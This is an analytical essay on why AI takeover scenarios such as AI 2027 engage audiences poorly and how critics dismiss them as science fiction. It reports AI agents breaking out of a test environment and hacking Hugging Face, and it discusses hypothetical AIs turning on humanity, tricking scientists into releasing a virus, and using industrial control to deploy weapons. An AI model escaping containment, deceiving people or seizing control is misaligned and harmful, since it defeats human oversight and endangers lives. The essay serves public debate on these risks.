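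Messinger also acknowledged that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how. Messinger estimated that an hour of watching was worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because video viewers are a less selected group and probably less engaged. On those assumptions, the 1.4 million hours of viewing were worth between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading, and the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between 34 cents and $34. In January 2026, a commenter who works on animal welfare asked what the videos were meant to achieve and how the team would measure it. Messinger answered that "we don't know how much impact we're having".

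## Why most pieces draw little engagement

A takeover story can fail because people never open it, or because they read or watch it and then do nothing. Few people opened 7okis's walkthrough on Bilibili, which has 105 views. The 80,000 Hours video has about ten million, but nobody knows how many of its viewers acted on it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed explanation of these failures in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that telling the public so has not built a movement. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and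 engage poorly with information unrelated to their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that applying the first and third of these ideas to AI is "inferential", because nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI. The evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, so even sound findings may not apply to takeover stories.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, which dates from 1986, awareness of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. In a typical experiment, one group writes about their own death and another writes about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. The researchers then measure how strongly each group defends its view of the world. In a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had thought about their death more strongly preferred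 the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it. In a footnote, they also suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" existential risk.

The effect of death reminders on people's defence of their worldview has replicated badly. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) had 21 American labs repeat the 1994 study with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the labs designed their own version from the published article, and the others followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues caution that the effect may still be real. The labs collected their data between September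 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failure, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews the whole literature, covering between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Its statistical methods often gave conflicting results. It concludes that some of the effects are real, many may be spurious, and most of the studies were too small. It advises anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which means the death reminder would account for roughly 3% of the variation in people's responses (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

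The theory's claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain. Some of them then completed word fragments such as "coff", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death brought death-related words to mind, especially when the word task followed immediately. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this contradicts a common assumption among terror management researchers, that people suppress thoughts of death immediately and the thoughts return later. If viewers shut extinction out of their minds as soon as they heard about it, the effect should have been stronger after a delay.

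Even a strong effect would explain only part of the low engagement. It might lead someone who has reached the extinction scene to dismiss the story as science fiction, but it can't explain why nobody opened a piece whose title never mentioned death. Siliconversations put death in the title of "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and that video still led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians, though its viewers were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

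Some of the successes that Trippenbach and colleagues cite are also about death. They found that stories about suicides linked to chatbots drew the most public interest of any AI stories. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They say it worked because nuclear war felt close to people's experience, since millions remembered the Second World War and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This may well be right, but it would mean that the film's success depended on how familiar the danger felt, and that viewers could cope with a film about mass death.

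### Exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a steady percentage. Schonger and Sele illustrate it in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) with the legend of a ruler who agrees to reward the inventor of chess with one grain of rice for the first square of the board and double the previous amount for each square after that. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gives a more realistic example, in which a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number grows by 26% a day. After 30 days, it has about a million cases. Someone who adds the first day's increase of 253 cases thirty times would expect fewer than 9,000.

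This bias is much better supported than the effect of death reminders. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people estimated how an epidemic would grow, when COVID-19 had already made everyone aware of the problem. They still guessed far too low, especially when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced. They did better with a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line.

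A reader who expects progress to be steady is likely to find the middle of *AI 2027* absurd, because Agent-2 triples the pace of progress and only months later Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress every week. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite *AI 2027* as an example, argue that such a story "feels" unrealistic and is therefore easy to dismiss.

However, the experiments ask people to work out for themselves where a trend will lead, while a scenario shows its readers month by month. A short explanation can also reduce the bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, researchers told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. This changed their estimates of the virus's growth, and the research also found that correcting the mistake increased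 support for social distancing. A video could explain METR's doubling times in much the same way, so the bias is a reason to explain the growth rather than avoid the subject.

People can also doubt an exponential trend for good reasons. Douthat understood the arithmetic in *AI 2027* but questioned the speed of its robot factories because factories need land and supply chains. Real exponential trends often level off, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. To find out how much of the disbelief comes from bias, researchers would have to ask readers why they don't believe the story.

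Knowing that something will happen soon may not make people care more about it. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Menon and Zhang gave Americans an expert forecast that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The survey took place in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away. People who read that date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the later ones. The forecast gave them the date, so they didn't have to extrapolate it, and exponential growth bias can't explain their lack of alarm.

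### Dangers with no link to everyday life

The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. In the usual experiment, people judge whether some adjectives describe themselves and whether others describe someone else, such as a celebrity. They later remember more of the adjectives they compared with themselves. Psychologists have found this many times since 1977. *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect* (2026) adds that, in one version of the effect, relevance to oneself matters more than familiarity. If the same is true of stories, audiences could know *The Terminator* well and still feel that a takeover has nothing to do with them.

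These experiments measure memory, but Trippenbach and colleagues use them to explain engagement. People plausibly also engage more with what affects them personally, but a test of remembered adjectives doesn't show that. The argument is stronger when combined with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A parent can recall a news report about a teenager who died after confiding in a chatbot, but nobody can recall a case of what Trippenbach and colleagues describe as "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines".

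A takeover story can still let its audience imagine themselves in it. Spartz titled a video "What You Would See During an AI Takeover", and it got more than two million views. The BBC film spends a tenth of its length on mass job losses, a danger many viewers can relate to their own work.

The two 80,000 Hours videos allow a rough comparison between an abstract danger and a concrete one, because the takeover in *AI 2027* is imaginary and Grok's "MechaHitler" posts happened. The Grok video was slightly better at attracting clicks and keeping viewers, but it reached far fewer people.

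### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their own test to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

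The survey used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message a little more than three times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" votes from its "most" votes. A message that appears 100 times and gets 40 "most" votes and 15 "least" votes scores +25. If people chose at random, it would get about 25 of each and score about zero. Best-worst scaling has an advantage over asking for ratings, because many people rate almost everything highly, and here they have to choose.

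Jobs ranked first. Children also did very well and had the most consistent scores across the three wordings. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

The wording of a single message could make a large difference. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Three sentences are a small sample of what could be written about extinction, so the test is better evidence about the sentences used than about their subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could compare only a limited number of messages.

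In the body of the paper, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract exaggerates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats the claim.

The test also ranks messages only against each other, with one winner and one loser per question. Jobs could therefore come first even if none of the 18 messages would persuade people to sign a petition, and some theme has to come last even if all of them would. Nobody in the survey had to sign anything. The focus groups give another reason to be careful about the jobs result, because participants who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political problem and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

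Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the low scores that messages about diffuse or long-term threats "struggle to capture attention". Their test can't show this, because the survey showed the messages to people who had already agreed to answer questions. On YouTube, a video competes with everything else on the screen, and a story about the end of the world may do well there. The messages in the test were also too short to have a plot, and Messinger thought the plot was one reason the 80,000 Hours video succeeded.

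The organisations behind the test work on campaigns of this kind, so they have a professional interest in finding a message that works. They also want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, so it would have suited them better if talking about extinction had worked. This makes a deliberate slant less likely, but an independent test would be more convincing.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur, describes a trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

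Extinction ranked last in both countries even though the tests used different methods, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of wording. The results differ on what works best. Jobs ranked first in the United States but scored only moderately in Britain, and the environment wasn't among the six themes tested in the United States. According to the forum post, job losses are often the first harm people mention in surveys, so asking people what worries them doesn't necessarily reveal what would make them act.

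### Worried when asked

Polls show a similar gap between worry and priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and they describe this share as steady. But when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The two results are compatible because it is easy to tell a pollster you are concerned about AI when you don't have to compare it with other problems, as you do in a ranking.

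The 60% figure is in doubt. The forum post cites Seismic's five-country survey as showing that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which is far from steady. Either at least one of these accounts is wrong, or they compare answers to different questions. Neither suggests that three years of warnings made people more worried.

Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat AI as a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% did both. Roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction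 therefore named AI as a top issue, only slightly more than the one in 17 among voters overall.

Some of these voters may still care about AI, since the group would include a voter who ranked it third. Some may also expect extinction in the distant future or think that no politician can prevent it. But these voters already accept the most alarming claim in any takeover scenario, so another video making it is unlikely to change their priorities.

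Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and executives, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. A smaller peak came in August 2025, but it coincided with a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide" after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, also rose.

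This is reasonable evidence that the suicide story made people curious about regulation, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence that few people were interested in takeover stories, because "AI extinction" is an odd phrase to search for. Someone who had just watched the 80,000 Hours video would be more likely to type "AI 2027" or "superintelligence", so Trippenbach and colleagues' graphs would have missed most of the curiosity it aroused. At its average pace, the video would have had more than three million views by mid-September 2025, yet the paper reports no separate peak for it.

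### Small channels, long texts and copies

Most online posts get few views whatever their subject, so a post about AI takeover with a hundred views needs no special explanation. Views also depend heavily on the channel. ControlAI paid another channel to make a video with it, and that one video got about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. All of these videos were about AI risk, so fear of death is a poor explanation for the difference. The other channel already had an audience, and its creators knew how to make videos for it.

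Until recently, people worried about AI risk had little reason to learn how to reach a popular audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions. This funding prepared people to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and government, but few of them had an audience on YouTube.

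A head start matters because an audience can grow by recommendation. Suppose every 100 viewers of a video lead to another 90, because they share it or YouTube recommends it to others after they like it. Those 90 lead to another 81, and so on, so the total is ten times the first audience. If every 100 viewers lead to 99 more, the total is a hundred times the first audience. In general, a first audience of N grows to N ÷ (1 − r), where r is the number of new viewers each viewer brings.

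With this formula, a video can get many times more views than another if it is slightly more appealing or starts with more viewers. If 50,000 people had come to the 80,000 Hours video from the newsletter and other promotion, r would have to be about 0.994 for it to reach 8.9 million views. The same video on a channel with 20 initial viewers would have got about 3,600. The starting figures are invented, and r would change over time in practice, but such gaps can appear even if all viewers feel the same way about extinction.

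Promotion still doesn't explain everything. The Grok video could draw on the same newsletter and the subscribers the first video had brought in, but it did much worse. The story in *AI 2027* seems to have made people unusually willing to watch or share it.

Many retellings also repeat one another. The nine Chinese pieces in the first study appeared within three days and all covered the same document, so someone who had read one had little reason to open the next. But the most successful retelling came out three months after *AI 2027*, when there were already many others. Being late didn't obviously hurt it, perhaps because it offered acting and a cinematic style that a written summary couldn't.

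A piece's length better explains why visitors read little of it than why few people visit. Someone who clicks on a link to *AI 2027* doesn't yet know that it is 71 pages long, and the average visit of under three minutes suggests that many people left when they found out. The Juejin post was short but had only 24 views. The 80,000 Hours video is more than half an hour long and drew millions of viewers, although the average view lasted less than ten minutes.

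That video also rules out the strongest version of the psychological argument, because millions of people chose to watch it even though it described exponential progress and human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that ten million views is a small fraction of English speakers, and that these viewers may be unusually tolerant of such stories. That is possible, but most successful videos on any subject reach only a small fraction of the public. The view count shows that takeover stories can draw a large audience, but not how most people would react to one.

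### Giving people something to do

The case against extinction messages is stronger when the goal is action. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms that people already care about and use the resulting pressure to push for broader rules. Outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to pre-release safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that governments might stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots. Their most popular theme was jobs, but voters worried about jobs may ask for retraining or income support, neither of which would reveal whether a model was plotting against its developers.

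The forum post argues more simply that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not quite fair, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. But the townspeople also knew exactly which decision they wanted to change and who could change it.

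Takeover stories usually don't give their audience a specific action to take. Siliconversations did, by asking viewers to email their representatives. The 80,000 Hours video saved its advice for the end, which most viewers never reached. Some of the inaction that Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to psychology could therefore occur because a piece asks nothing of its audience or asks at the wrong point.

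The extinction message has also worked on some audiences. According to the forum post, a three-person team at ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A politician who agrees to a meeting about AI has more time to hear the argument than someone scrolling through videos, and has an obvious way to act on it.

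Campaigners may be able to talk about both everyday harms and extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages about AI risk and turned a dial to show which moments they liked. The message that appealed to all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and finally turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would respond, and the first of these took place within two weeks of the news about Hugging Face, when the part about the hack was unusually easy to believe.

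## Why critics dismiss takeover scenarios as science fiction, and the replies

Critics who call a takeover scenario science fiction can mean different things. Some mean that it uses skilful storytelling to make up for missing evidence. Others mean that nobody could test its claims, or that it doesn't explain how billions of people would physically be killed. Some critics suspect that technology companies profit from the story, and others point out that earlier predictions of technological doom were wrong. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

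Calling a takeover scenario science fiction doesn't always mean rejecting it. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on a sceptics' blog, calls the story "a sci-fi worst-case scenario" and describes it as unlikely, but finds its basic elements individually plausible. The blogger suggests that people who dispute the dates add twenty years, and asks whether that makes them feel much better.

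### Storytelling in place of evidence

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes the fullest case that AI 2027 is "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He enjoyed reading it and mostly applauds its aim of getting people to act, but he objects that the writers make each agent more impressive than the last without ever explaining how anyone builds it. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce synthetic (AI-made) training data day and night. Marcus answers that this works for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to make reliable data about subjects such as a drone war between India and Pakistan.

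Marcus notes that the scene moves to the politicians when the engineering becomes hard to describe. Readers hear that the president has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, and nobody in the room has to explain how it works. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus spot such techniques.

This is a fair description of the prose, but any forecast about future inventions has the same gap. Someone who could explain exactly how Agent-3's memory works could start building it now. A forecaster can only offer a trend and reasons to expect it to continue, and AI 2027 includes those in its research supplements. Marcus calls the timelines supplement thoughtful, but points out that it shows only that superhuman coders could arrive in 2027, and that just one of its three forecasts gave this at least a 50% chance. The scenario also requires those coders to develop drives of their own and turn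 on humanity.

Other critics examined the supplement's mathematics. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Much of it concerned the time horizon, the length of task an AI can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. The team gave about 45% weight to the possibility that this horizon grows faster than exponentially. In the version titotal examined, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. Another critic, Peter Johnson, joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years. The team answered him in its post on reactions to *AI 2027*.

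In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team admitted to bugs, said it had paid both critics $500, and defended the idea that growth in AI time horizons accelerates. It argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. The team also thinks going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, because planning and correcting mistakes matter at every length beyond a certain point.

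That argument is sound if superhuman AI arrives at all, but the early dates also depend on growth having begun to accelerate by 2025 and on each doubling being 10% faster, and the argument doesn't show either. With Lifland's estimates, fixing the faults that titotal and Johnson found, and a few the team found itself, moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

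A sceptic could conclude that the original numbers served only to make the story look rigorous. The team replies that large corrections are normal in a young field and that people have to make decisions about the future of AI anyway, so a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It compares the exercise to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no game predicts the actual war. Kokotajlo says the team wrote the story and the supplements side by side and used the timelines model mostly to check whether the story was reasonable. The estimates of computing power, however, went directly into the plot. The research therefore constrained the story, but the later events still depend mainly on the writers' judgement.

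### Why detail makes a story convincing

Marcus says *AI 2027* reminds him of the "Linda problem", an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when an extra detail fits the description so well that they forget it is also an extra condition.

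Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break accompanied by an invasion. The invasion gave them a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. *AI 2027* supplies causes throughout: the theft of Agent-2 intensifies the race, the race explains the committee's vote, and the vote leads to Agent-5. Each link makes the next event easier to believe, even though every added event lowers the probability of the whole plot. The NESS blogger can therefore find every element plausible and the scenario unlikely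 without contradiction.

Even the most likely story can be improbable, as the team's example of three shocks shows. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while the chance that only the crash happens is 15% (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7). A future with no shocks is more than twice as likely as any of the other seven combinations, so a forecaster who can write only one story should choose it, but will still be wrong about two times in three. In practice the shocks are probably linked, since a war over Taiwan could easily crash the market. If all three always happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would fall from 66% to 30%.

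Marcus uses similar arithmetic to dismiss the race ending. He supposes that it depends on eight independent steps and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. Multiplying these chances gives about one in 26 billion. He concludes that an asteroid is far more likely to hit him, but his result depends almost entirely on the 5% estimate.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
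| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus gives no reason for choosing 5% over 50%. He assumes "for simplicity" that the steps in *AI 2027* are independent, but some steps make others more likely. If an AI already does research better than any human, a better successor becomes much more likely. He also counts a late step as a failed one, although he says elsewhere in the piece that a delay would push back the rest of the timeline. And his calculation covers only one route to disaster. If ten mutually exclusive takeover stories each had a 1% chance, each would be improbable, but the chance of a takeover would be 10%.

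The conjunction rule is thus a good reason to doubt that events will follow the plot of *AI 2027*, and its writers also doubted that they would. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will take over in some other way. Marcus seems to accept part of this, since he thinks society is unprepared for superhuman AI and he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

### Claims nobody can test

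Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction don't meet the basic standard of science. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said in a CNN report, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and she compared claims that fail this test to religious arguments. The report contrasts such predictions with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can test that promise by checking whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander, and it has neither.

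Attaching probabilities to these predictions makes them even harder to test. Suppose someone says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. If humanity survives, that person can say survival was always more likely, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

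Khlaaf was talking about extinction claims in general. *AI 2027* can be checked in a way that a bare percentage can't, because its plot contains dated milestones. The team also invited sceptics to bet against it. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", as judged in April 2028. Kulveit will pay $800 if he loses and receive $100 if he wins, so the team needs only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even on average. In its post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the team nevertheless joked that these terms were practically a gift to Kulveit. The small stakes are weak evidence of anyone's confidence, but the bets commit both sides to a date and a judge.

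In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the forecast pace.

| What the team forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
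| Date when that company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team graded its own predictions, but it didn't choose the most flattering method. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given 75%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and an equal average would have given that topic too much weight. It also admitted that one correct passage, on how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true at publication. The results on time horizons were less clear, since progress was slightly ahead of the trajectory from the team's original model but only about two-thirds as fast as the curve on the graph it had published by mistake.

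Some of these results count against the sceptics. Marcus had expected agents like Agent-1 to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. The AI Futures Project pointed out that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already had annualised revenue of more than $500 million. The misses also weren't limited to people who believed in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey designed partly to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*. The survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, and the best actual score was 81%.

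A narrower version of Khlaaf's objection still holds. The team treats most missed predictions as a change of speed, so a slow year delays the predicted takeover without making it less likely. The team says it would check whether events were "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it doesn't define what would count. It also doubts that anyone will be able to say with much confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether the story's rapid takeoff will begin in 2027. The milestones tested so far concern AI's capabilities and earnings, whereas the race ending depends on the goals AI will have.

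Researchers can test parts of an argument that predicts extinction, even though they can't test extinction directly. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, gives an example from the debate about nuclear winter. Modellers had predicted that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. By Landau-Taylor's account, smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared much faster than the models implied. A takeover scenario could meet much of Khlaaf's demand by listing comparable observations in advance, such as what tests of an advanced model's goals should find if the scenario is right.

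### From a design to a weapon

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks takeover stories overlook how hard it is to make a virus from a design. He told CNN that it is like building a Lego model without instructions, when one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. The temperature and the order of the steps both have to be right. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He added that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but such weapons remain rare because laws and police control the supply of materials.

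Nuclear plots have similar gaps. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) cites a RAND report that found AI couldn't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards around them. That could change if armed forces built AI into the chain of decisions. RAND also described an attack with new pathogens, but assumed that people would plan and carry it out.

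*How would AI kill all humans?*, a CNA commentary by a professor in Sydney, argues that takeover scenarios confuse intelligence with power. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI turns the planet into paperclip factories. The commentary argues that this would require planning permission, and that opponents would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, much as people already do when companies want to build data centres.

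Asked about bioweapons, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out that scientists already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, and said a much smarter system might trick one of them into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of a human. Neither reply fully answers Xing's objection, because skilled people with good equipment also fail to make things work. But turning a design into a physical virus may be easier than he implies. According to CNA, Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, ordered them by post from a commercial laboratory, and spent a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. Making a virus that spreads unnoticed and kills everyone would still be much harder than making one that works in a test tube.

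The plot of *AI 2027* contains a better reply than the one Larsen gave in the interview. By the time Consensus-1 releases its weapons in 2030, governments have spent about two years letting AI run factories, armies and much of the economy. The officials who might refuse planning permission or trace a suspicious order have been taking its advice. Xing's objection is strong against an AI that escapes from a data centre and starts with nothing, but weaker against one that people have willingly put in charge of industry. To dismiss the second scenario, a sceptic has to argue that governments wouldn't hand over so much control or, as Douthat did in his interview with Kokotajlo, that robots would take far longer to build than the story allows.

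Soares prefers a more general defence. He said he worries about an AI that could begin with almost nothing and end up with weapons of its own, not one that takes existing nuclear weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued similarly in Prothom Alo's article that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably couldn't give all the right answers. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving". He accepts it in conversation but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes laws.

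People can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing the moves, so it's unreasonable to demand the exact method of an AI takeover. But they are confident about the champion because they know the rules and have seen the champion win many games, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity in the physical world. Russell's comparison explains why a list of methods might be incomplete, but it can't show that a winning method exists. Xing's missing steps are also a useful guide to prevention, because governments can add safeguards wherever a plot could fail in a laboratory or supply chain.

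### Who gains from the story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of doom on everyone else. He complains that journalists rarely ask where such claims come from and assume that the people who build the technology must know best. He thinks technology companies have long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the idea of a machine that could end the world flatters its makers.

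Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments were "sci-fi" and tempting for the leading laboratories because they help recruit a certain kind of person. Marcus describes works like *AI 2027* as practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors think AGI is near. He adds that a plot about rivalry with China encourages hawks in both countries to fund the race. Other sceptics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

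The obvious reply is that many of the people giving the warnings don't work for these companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and Kokotajlo has left OpenAI. Russell has warned about AI from a university, while Yudkowsky and Soares work for a research institute and want nobody to build superintelligence. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to set up their laboratories. If so, Ball has the order of events wrong, since the story came before the companies that he says imposed it. But this also makes Marcus's worry more credible, because earlier warnings may have helped to start the race they were meant to prevent.

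*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI shows he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, but not that his other assumptions came from somewhere else. This is a reasonable point about former employees in general, but it applies less well to Kokotajlo, who published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, about a year before OpenAI hired him, as *Introducing AI 2027* recounts.

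A financial interest is a good reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't make their claim false. When a drug company says its product works, a careful doctor checks the trial data and independent research. Readers can likewise set aside an AI company's warning and ask whether the argument still holds when Russell makes it. Sceptics can have a financial interest too. In his critique, Marcus says that people who spread stories of imminent AGI don't want anyone to read his newsletter, and then he asks for subscriptions.

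### Apocalypses that did not arrive

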